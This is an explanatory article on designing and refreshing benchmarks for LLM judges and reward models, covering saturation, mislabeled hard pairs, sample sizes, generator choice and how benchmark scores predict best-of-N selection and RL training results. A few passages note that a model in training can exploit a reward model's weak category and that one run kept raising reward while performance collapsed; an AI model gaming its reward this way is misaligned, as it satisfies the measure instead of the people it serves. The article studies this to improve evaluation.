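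A set of errors that neither GPT-4o nor a 7-billion-parameter model can detect could still separate GPT-4o from a stronger judge. On the olympiad proofs in Hard2Verify, which come from stronger generators than any in this study, GPT-5 rejected most of the wrong steps, while Llama-3.3-70B rejected only a tenth. Pairs from the strongest generators are therefore useful as long as some judges can judge them correctly.

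### Benchmarks age as judges improve

A benchmark is saturated when the best judges score so high that it no longer separates them. This happens because the pairs stay the same while judges improve. Suppose a pair's difficulty matches the ability of the best judge of its year. Including lucky guesses, that judge is right 75% of the time. A later judge that is 3 units more able will be right 98% of the time, and its verdict will give about a quarter as much information about its ability.

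JudgeBench went through much of this change in two years. OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, scored 75%. The best score passed 80% in 2025 and reached 93% in September 2026. In *Reliability without Validity*, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with 96.4% of the labels and Claude Opus 4.6 with 95.6%, although Opus had the higher kappa. The coding pairs saturated first, when o3-mini got all 42 right in 2025.

Descriptions of a benchmark's difficulty can go out of date just as quickly. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (March 2026) calls RewardBench close to saturation but describes JudgeBench as highly challenging because GPT-4o and top reward models score only about 64%. That figure dates from 2024, and o1-preview, also from 2024, scored 75%. The AIMS Lab also lists JudgeBench as unsaturated, which is true for weaker judges but increasingly doubtful for the best ones.

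RewardBench 2 leaves more room for the best judges to improve, but less than its scores suggest. *Skill-RM* (June 2026) reports a score of 84.1% on RewardBench 2 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, the second-highest in its table. The same model scored 80.0% on JudgeBench. GPT-4o scored 64.9% on RewardBench 2 and 59.8% on JudgeBench. Because most RewardBench 2 items set one correct response against three wrong ones, a judge that scores 84.1% could be choosing correctly in as many as 94% of the pairwise comparisons.

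Rerunning a benchmark's pipeline with a newer generator can make the pairs harder again, but leaves fewer of them. Tan and colleagues started with 1,400 knowledge questions and got usable pairs on 347 of them with GPT-4o and on 233 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The number of reasoning pairs fell from 98 to 51. A much stronger generator would answer most of those questions correctly every time, so benchmark builders eventually need harder questions as well as a newer generator.

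### Selecting pairs by the judges' mistakes

Another way to get hard pairs is to run some judges on a large pool and keep the pairs they get wrong. Men, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-RewardBench*, used a moderate version of this. Their benchmark tests whether models that read both text and images can judge the individual steps of an agent's work, such as choosing a button on a web page. They built it as follows:

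1. Ten models wrote responses to each task.
2. The researchers sampled ten pairs per task, each with a correct and an incorrect response.
3. Three small models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, judged every pair in both orders.
4. The researchers ranked the ten pairs by the small models' accuracy and kept mostly those of medium difficulty.
5. Three graduate students removed pairs with wrong labels. The two rounds of filtering cut the set from 1,443 pairs to 1,136.

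Pairs that were hard for the small models were also harder for the other judges, so the small models could be used to estimate difficulty with little compute. The finished benchmark was hard even for much larger models. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best average, 61.6%, just ahead of GPT-4o at 61.4%.

Filtering had removed the pairs that were easy for the three small models, which put them at a disadvantage as judges. On planning tasks, they scored 31.8%, 45.3% and 45.7%, the three lowest results of the twelve judges and all worse than guessing. Pixtral-12B, one of the three, scored 18.9% on web planning but had the highest score of any judge on web perception, so its low planning score probably isn't due to general weakness. Benchmark builders who filter pairs with a set of judges should leave those judges out of the ranking.

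On the safety pairs, the more capable judges did worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 22.4% and GPT-4o 39.2%, while the small Phi-3.5-vision scored highest at 51.9%, about what guessing would give. The basic Rasch model cannot represent this because it assumes that a more able judge always has a better chance of being right. A common extension multiplies θ − b by a slope for each pair, and a negative slope means that better judges do worse on that pair. The cause may be a real weakness in capable models or a wrong label.

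Jiang and colleagues did not remove any pairs for being easy, but their hard tier consists of the pairs the best judges most often got wrong. On the hard code-generation pairs, 21 of the 26 judges scored below 50%. Sorting the pairs this way guarantees some of these low scores. Suppose four judges guess at random on 1,000 pairs, and a pair counts as hard if at least three of them get it wrong. About 313 pairs will qualify, and the four judges will have scored about 20% on them. If they guessed again on the same pairs, they would score about 50%.

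Luck can't explain the whole result, because judges that were probably too weak to help define the tiers, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash (43.4%), also scored below 50%. These judges must share some of the stronger judges' mistakes, unless some of the labels are wrong. Either way, the hard tier is a poor basis for ranking judges. AceCodeRM-7B, which scored 54.0% on all the code-generation pairs, did slightly better on the hard ones than QwQ-32B, which scored 76.9% overall.

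### Wrong labels collect among the hardest pairs

Selecting the pairs on which a good judge disagrees with the label also selects mislabeled pairs, because the judge will disagree with a wrong label whenever it picks the better response. Suppose 30 of 1,000 pairs are mislabeled, and the judge disagrees with the label on all 30 and on 10% of the other 970. The selected set then contains 97 hard pairs with correct labels and 30 mislabeled pairs, so the mislabeled share rises from 3% to 24%.

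A stricter filter makes the problem worse. If a second judge also missed 10% of the correctly labelled pairs, independently of the first, both judges would miss only about 10 of them. The filter would keep those 10 and all 30 wrongly labelled pairs, so three quarters of the remaining pairs would have the wrong label. Real judges share many mistakes, so more correctly labelled pairs would remain, but the share of wrong labels would still rise.

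In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured the effect on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs whose 50,000 validation images people have relabelled twice. By one relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. The share was 28% among the images that one older classifier got wrong, and 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers used as filters got wrong. Each time a stricter filter halved the number of remaining images, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4.

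Image classifiers choose among 1,000 categories instead of two responses, so these figures don't carry over directly to judges, but the arithmetic does. The share of wrong labels after filtering equals the original share times the fraction of wrong labels that survive, divided by the fraction of all items that survive. For the 1,000 pairs, where every wrong label survives, this is 3% × 1 / 0.127, or about 24%.

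*RankJudge* found the same pattern among its own pairs. It rated each pair's difficulty from the judges' results, and a hand-checked sample showed that faulty and ambiguous pairs were concentrated among the hardest. *RankJudge* also fine-tuned a small model on equal numbers of pairs from three difficulty bands. Training on the easiest 60% produced a judge that scored more than twice as high as one trained on the hardest 20%. The paper takes this as further evidence of bad labels, but a small model could also have difficulty learning from the hardest pairs when the labels are right.

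They therefore removed the hardest 5% of the pairs. This hardly changed the ranking of the judges (Spearman correlation of at least 0.997 with the ranking on all pairs), because nearly every judge had failed these pairs and they gave little information about which judges were better. But the cut may also remove sound pairs that only a future judge could get right, and it has to be recalculated whenever the set of judges changes.

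Wrong labels may already limit the top scores on JudgeBench. Land and Bikel's audit flagged 21 of its 241 pairs, and GPT-5.4 confirmed 81% of the flags across the whole audit. If that rate holds for JudgeBench, about 17 of the 241 pairs, or 7%, have unreliable labels. A perfect judge that disagreed with all of those labels would score about 93%, the same as GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 96.4% agreement with the answer key suggests that the true share of unreliable labels is lower, unless the model makes some of the same mistakes as the key. Either way, bad labels may account for differences of a few points between the best judges.

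The solution is to check the labels again after filtering. To build ImageNet-A, people hand-picked the clear images from those an older classifier got wrong. In a blind check, one annotator judged 10% of its labels wrong, a share no higher than in ImageNet itself. Checking 127 surviving pairs is much less work than checking 1,000, but it can still take a long time. Hard2Verify's experts spent more than 500 hours on 200 solutions. At that rate, checking both responses in 127 pairs would take over 600 hours.

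### How many pairs it takes to separate two judges

Even with perfect labels, a small benchmark can't separate judges of similar ability. The 95% margin of error for a score p on n pairs is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 5 points either way on JudgeBench's 350 pairs and 15 points on its 42 coding pairs. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 cases, according to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), so a score of 84% has a margin of less than 2 points. Even o3-mini's perfect coding score is uncertain, because a judge with a true accuracy of 93% would get all 42 pairs right about 5% of the time.

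When two judges evaluate the same pairs, only the pairs on which exactly one of them is right help separate them. Suppose two judges score 95% and 93% on JudgeBench, and exactly one of them is right on 21 pairs. The higher-scoring judge would be right on 14 of those pairs and the other on 7. Two equally good judges would split at least that unevenly about 19% of the time, so the 2-point lead is weak evidence that the first judge is better. At the same rate of disagreement, reducing the margin of error on the difference to 2 points would take about 570 pairs in total.

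More pairs can reveal a difference that a small set misses. On JudgeBench's original 154 knowledge pairs, Llama 3.1 70B led GPT-4o by less than 1 point. When Tan and colleagues expanded the set to 770 pairs using the same generator, the lead grew to 6 points. Far fewer pairs can separate judges whose scores are far apart. In *RankJudge*, a ranking of the 21 judges based on a random 10% of the verdicts had a correlation above 0.95 with the full ranking.

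## Which generator suits the judge's intended use

A benchmark can rank judges accurately on its own pairs and still lead a team to choose the wrong judge, because the team may need to grade quite different responses. Some argue that builders should test judges on responses from the strongest generators available, and others that they should use responses from the system the judges will grade, such as a small model in training or the model behind one product.

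### The case for each position

The argument for strong generators has three premises. First, their errors are the hardest to catch, since verifiers' true negative rate falls as generators get stronger. Second, future systems will make more errors of this kind, so the benchmark will stay useful for longer. Third, a judge that catches subtle errors should also catch crude ones, so one hard benchmark can serve everyone. Jiang and colleagues reasoned similarly when they built CodeJudgeBench using models newer than GPT-4o.

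The third premise is doubtful, because Kong and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 overlooked many errors of kinds it rarely made itself. Very hard pairs also reveal little about cheaper judges, which mostly guess on them. The errors of today's strongest model only roughly predict the errors its successors will make.

The argument for matched generators is that a judge's error rates depend on whose responses it evaluates, and errors on responses it will never evaluate in practice don't matter to the team using it. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, apply this reasoning to training. They object to deliberately damaged responses because a reward model doesn't encounter them when it is used to train a real model.

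The main objection to matching is that each team has to build and label its own pairs, which go out of date whenever the generator changes. Matching may also be unnecessary if a team only wants to know which judge is best, since swapping RankJudge's generator hardly changed the order of the judges that had written no pairs. A team that needs to know how many wrong answers will get through can't rely on a stable ranking, because the judges' error rates can all change while their order stays the same.

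### Picking the best of several responses

Malik and colleagues tested whether scores on RewardBench 2 predict how useful a reward model is in practice. The benchmark uses 20 generators, and the selection varies by subject. Five strong models wrote the responses to prompts with precise formatting rules, which are difficult to follow. The safety pool includes a model with only half a billion parameters, because most recent models handle harmful requests correctly and produce too few wrong responses.

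In the same study, factuality questions were about equally difficult whether all four candidate responses came from one model or from several, and reward models' scores on the different versions had correlations above 0.85. Mixing generators therefore seems to do little harm on these questions, at least when the benchmark's builders draw the correct and wrong responses at random from a varied pool.

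In the practical test, Tülu 3 8B SFT, a small model not yet trained on preferences, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests. Each of 113 reward models picked the response it scored highest, and the researchers graded the picks. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with their average results in this best-of-16 selection.

Malik and colleagues deliberately chose a weak generator. They also tried stronger models of similar size, but these answered so many questions correctly that the choice among 16 responses made less difference. With those generators, reward models' results on one test no longer predicted their results on another. The 0.87 figure therefore applies to a generator that often makes mistakes, and the benchmark may be much worse at predicting how well a reward model selects from a frontier model's responses.

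The form of the test matters as well as the generator. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a judge on 5,000 prompts with four responses each. The judge's scores correlated moderately (0.47) with the reference labels across all responses, but using the judge to pick the best response to each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random choice.

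Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help a judge choose among responses to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and the judge gave tied scores in 67% of comparisons. In a separate test with two responses per prompt, comparing them side by side raised the share of the possible improvement the judge captured from 21% to 61%. A team could therefore choose a generator that matches the intended use and still get a misleading result by testing the judge in the wrong format.

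### Training a model

Training is a harder test of a reward model, because the generator shifts toward whatever the reward model scores highly. Malik and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B SFT with 17 different reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Four of the reward models show how the results varied:

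| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 selection | Generator after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, highest benchmark score | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built on Tülu 3 8B, highest benchmark score | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Built on Tülu 3 8B, lowest score with normal training data | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on Tülu 3 8B, trained on reversed preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

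The Llama-based reward model was the best of the 17 on the benchmark and at selection, but training with it hardly improved the generator. Its lineage differed only partly from the generator's, since Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model and differ in later training. Results were also worse when a reward model shared the generator's lineage but was trained on different prompts. The generator scored 57.0 and 58.5 after training with two such models.

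Three of the 17 reward models were deliberately bad. In the published scores for the other 14, the benchmark's correlation was 0.66 with best-of-16 selection but −0.72 with the results of training. The negative correlation comes mainly from the mismatched reward models, which had high benchmark scores. Although the benchmark identified bad reward models, it didn't help choose among decent ones. The nine matched models had benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.7, but the generators trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7.

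Malik and colleagues therefore advise teams to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model. The same caution applies to judges that write out their reasoning. *R-Align* (2026) tested two such judges that had similar scores on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. Training Qwen3-8B with one judge kept improving the model, while training with the other made its performance collapse even though its reward kept rising.

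*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation. Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but a reward model's errors on responses that the generator is unlikely to write have almost no effect on training. Some errors even help. If the generator often writes a mediocre response, scoring it too low can stop training from settling on it.

The proofs cover a simplified model with a single prompt and exact knowledge of how each change affects the expected reward. In experiments with real language models, versions of accuracy that account for the harm of each error usually predicted training results better, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

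The theory supports testing a reward model on responses from the generator it will train, but one such test may not be enough. The proof allows for errors on unlikely responses, though the probability it allows for those responses shrinks exponentially as training continues. A response that was too rare to matter at the start could therefore matter later.

### Benchmark scores and human votes after training

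Frick and colleagues used human votes to measure the results of training. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two parts. One contains 16,038 human preferences between responses from 20 popular models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. The other tests correctness on questions about knowledge, math, science, coding and instruction following.

For the correctness part, Frick and colleagues used Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini as generators. Each model was given up to 500 questions per subject and answered each question 32 times. The researchers generally dropped questions that a generator answered correctly less than 10% or more than 90% of the time, and took equal numbers of questions from each generator where possible. They expected a strong generator's responses to be harder to judge, so they included models of different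 strengths.

They then tested the benchmark's predictions in four steps:

1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts.
2. Nine reward models scored the responses. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and the researchers sampled a rejected one from the reward model's ranking.
3. They trained a copy of Llama on each reward model's choices with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of response pairs.
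4. They put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena with three unmodified Llama models and collected 12,190 votes.

Accuracy on the human preference pairs predicted the votes best, with a correlation of 0.77. A reward model's accuracy in reproducing the overall ranking of the 20 generators was almost unrelated to the votes. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes, but all nine reward models scored high on it, which left little range for a correlation.

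A reward model's score in its weakest category was more informative than its average score. Using low category scores raised the best correlation to 0.80. The researchers suggest that a model in training can exploit a weakness in any one area, so a high average may hide a weakness that matters.

With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures, so the best one will look better than it is. The results come from one generator and from DPO, which doesn't collect new responses as training changes the generator.

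The high correlation may come more from matching the labels than from matching the generator, because people supplied both the benchmark's preferences and the final votes. The main correctness results combine all four generators, so they don't show whether pairs from Llama-3-8B, the generator most closely related to the trained model, predicted the votes better than pairs from GPT-4o mini. That comparison would test the two positions directly.

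### Judges trained on older generators

Developers also have to choose generators for a judge's training data. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how judges trained on older models' responses perform when evaluating newer models' responses, and the reverse.

The older, weaker group of generators included Gemma2-9B and Qwen2-7B, and the newer, stronger group included Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each group also had a third model, which varied so that no judge trained on its own responses. On olympiad-style math problems, the weak generators had pass rates of 17–26% and the strong ones 42–50%. Both responses in a pair came from the same generator, and the weak and strong sets used the same questions.

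The researchers fine-tuned three models with 8 to 24 billion parameters, using three training methods. The table shows average accuracy, under the strict both-orders rule, on math questions that were not in the training data:

| Judges | Pairs from older generators | Pairs from newer generators |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 35.1% | 31.6% |
| Fine-tuned on older generators | 54.5% | 50.9% |
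| Fine-tuned on newer generators | 53.4% | 55.0% |

Every judge trained on the older generators scored 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on pairs from the newer ones. Most of this drop seems to come from the newer pairs being harder, rather than from outdated training. Before any fine-tuning, the three models already scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on the newer pairs, and the average drop was almost the same before and after fine-tuning. Singh and colleagues instead treat the drop as a failure to generalize.

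That drop before fine-tuning is also fairly clean evidence that stronger generators produce harder pairs, because the questions were the same and a style difference between two models couldn't reveal the answer. The effect was modest, though, given that the strong generators were right about twice as often.

Training on the newer generators was the better choice for a judge that has to evaluate both older and newer pairs. Compared with judges trained on the older generators, judges trained on the newer ones scored an average of 4.1 points higher on newer pairs, with gains ranging from 0.3 to 7.6 points. On older pairs, they scored an average of 1.1 points lower, with individual changes ranging from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1.

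Changes on MMLU-Pro's knowledge questions were smaller. Judges trained on older generators scored 0.1 to 1.8 points lower on newer ones. Training on newer generators instead raised those scores by 1.3 to 4.4 points and lowered scores on older pairs by at most 0.2 points. These results support the idea that learning to judge strong generators carries over to weaker ones, although none of the generators was close to the frontier.

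Updating an existing judge was less effective than training a new one from scratch. Singh and colleagues took math judges trained with DPO on responses from older generators and trained them further on responses from newer ones. The extra training added 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points of accuracy on newer pairs, while training from scratch added 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4. They conclude that the extra training nearly removes the advantage of training from scratch, but these figures suggest otherwise.

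New questions often caused larger losses than new generators. In 17 of 18 math comparisons, judges scored 2.1 to 10.2 points lower on questions they hadn't trained on than on questions they had, even though the responses were new in both cases. Teams that match only the generator may therefore miss a larger source of error.

### Measuring misses on the generator's own errors

Some systems check an answer several times and return it only if the verifier accepts it every time. In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) argues that predicting how well this works requires measuring how often the verifier misses errors made by the generator it will check. Using another model's errors, or planted errors, would give the wrong miss rate.

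Let p be the share of the generator's answers that are correct, and let α be the chance that the verifier accepts a particular wrong answer. Suppose for now that it accepts every correct answer. After k checks, the share of correct answers among those that remain is

p / (p + (1 − p) × E[α^k]),

where E[α^k] is the average of α^k over the generator's wrong answers. This average depends on how the misses are distributed, as well as on the overall miss rate. Take a generator that is right half the time and a verifier that accepts 30% of its errors:

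| How the verifier misses 30% of errors | Correct after 1 check | After 5 checks | After 10 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every error has a 30% chance of acceptance | 76.9% | 99.8% | 99.999% |
| Han's example, where some errors are much harder than others | 76.9% | 95.3% | 98.2% |
| It always accepts 30% of errors and never accepts the rest | 76.9% | 76.9% | 76.9% |

One check gives the same result in all three cases. More checks help a lot if the verifier misses errors at random, but they don't help if it keeps missing the same ones. A generator that tends to make those errors is therefore more dangerous than the average miss rate suggests.

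Han assumes that repeated verdicts on one answer are independent once α is fixed, which is reasonable for repeated runs of one verifier but not for a mix of different verifiers. The middle row also depends on assuming a particular distribution for α, but the conclusion that extra checks bring diminishing returns requires only that α varies between errors.

It is unrealistic to assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer, and Han also analyzes the case where it rejects some. In one example, the share of correct answers peaks at 78.7% after five checks and falls to 62.3% after twenty, because the later checks remove correct answers faster than they remove the remaining errors.

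Han tested the theory only on simulated data. The formula would work for errors from any source, so it doesn't prove that generators differ. Evidence for that has to come from experiments such as those by Zhou and colleagues, which Han cites. The formula does show how much such a difference can matter once a system relies on repeated checks.

A team can run the proposed measurement by collecting the generator's own wrong answers and having the verifier judge each one at least twice. Two verdicts per answer are enough to estimate how strongly the verifier's misses repeat, but finding the share of errors it never catches takes many more. In Han's simulation, fifty verdicts per answer could separate errors that the verifier always accepts from errors it accepts 97% of the time, but five couldn't.

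### Two teams choosing a judge

Suppose a team wants a judge to rank eight answers from a small model and show users the best one. The team should collect real users' questions and sample eight answers to each from that exact model, with the same prompt and settings as in the product. Each test pair should contain one correct and one wrong answer to the same question. The wrong answers should include contradictions and other visible faults as often as the model produces them.

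Adding a frontier model's errors to the benchmark could lead this team to choose the wrong judge. Suppose one judge rejects 80% of the small model's errors and 30% of a frontier model's, while another rejects 70% and 50%. If both accept correct answers equally often, the first is better for this product. A benchmark built from the strongest generators would rank the second higher.

The team should also test selection from full sets of eight answers, which pair accuracy doesn't measure. If a random pick is right 40% of the time, a perfect pick 70% and the judge's pick 61%, the judge achieves 21 of the 30 possible points of improvement, or 70%. If the team later uses the judge to train the model, it should also run a short training test, because Malik and colleagues' best reward model for selection was among the worst for training.

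Suppose another team needs a judge to check a frontier model's proofs. The team should have that model attempt each problem several times and ask experts to mark the attempts. The best pairs would contain a valid proof and a flawed proof of the same result. Problems on which every attempt fails can supply flawed proofs for the judge to assess individually. The judge will read one proof at a time when deployed, so the team should report TPR and TNR as well as accuracy on pairs.

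Expert time is the main constraint. If the model's proofs are valid 60% of the time, finding 100 flawed ones means grading about 250 proofs, or around 625 hours of work at the pace of Hard2Verify's experts. With 100 flawed proofs, a measured TNR of 70% would still have a margin of error of 9 points.

The team needs experts to read the proofs that the judge rejects and a random sample of those it accepts. Reading only the rejected proofs would save time, but the team would never find the errors that the judge misses. Errors are easier to find in proofs from an older model, and these proofs can help eliminate poor judges, but they would probably make the remaining judges look safer than they are.

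### Refreshing the pairs

Both teams will need new pairs when their generators change. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that learned reward models need updates as the model in training improves, and their tests need updates for the same reason. Builders can refresh pairs most easily when a program or another model supplies the labels. *RankJudge* points out that its pipeline needs no human label for each pair, so its builders can rerun it whenever they upgrade the generator or the model that checks the pairs. But the pipeline plants the flaws in its pairs, so a new generator changes how the flaws look more than which mistakes occur.

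Replacing all the pairs at once makes scores from different years impossible to compare. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends keeping some items fixed, adding new hidden ones, dating each release and regularly checking the results with people or on real tasks. Hidden items are less likely to leak into training data, though outsiders can't inspect them.

A judge benchmark's fixed items should include pairs from the old generator. Suppose a judge scored 80% last year and scores 72% on this year's pairs. If it still scores 80% on last year's pairs, the new ones are harder. If it scores 72% on both sets, the judge or its prompt has probably changed. To see whether the new generator's errors caused the difference, the team should compare scores only on questions that produced usable pairs both times.
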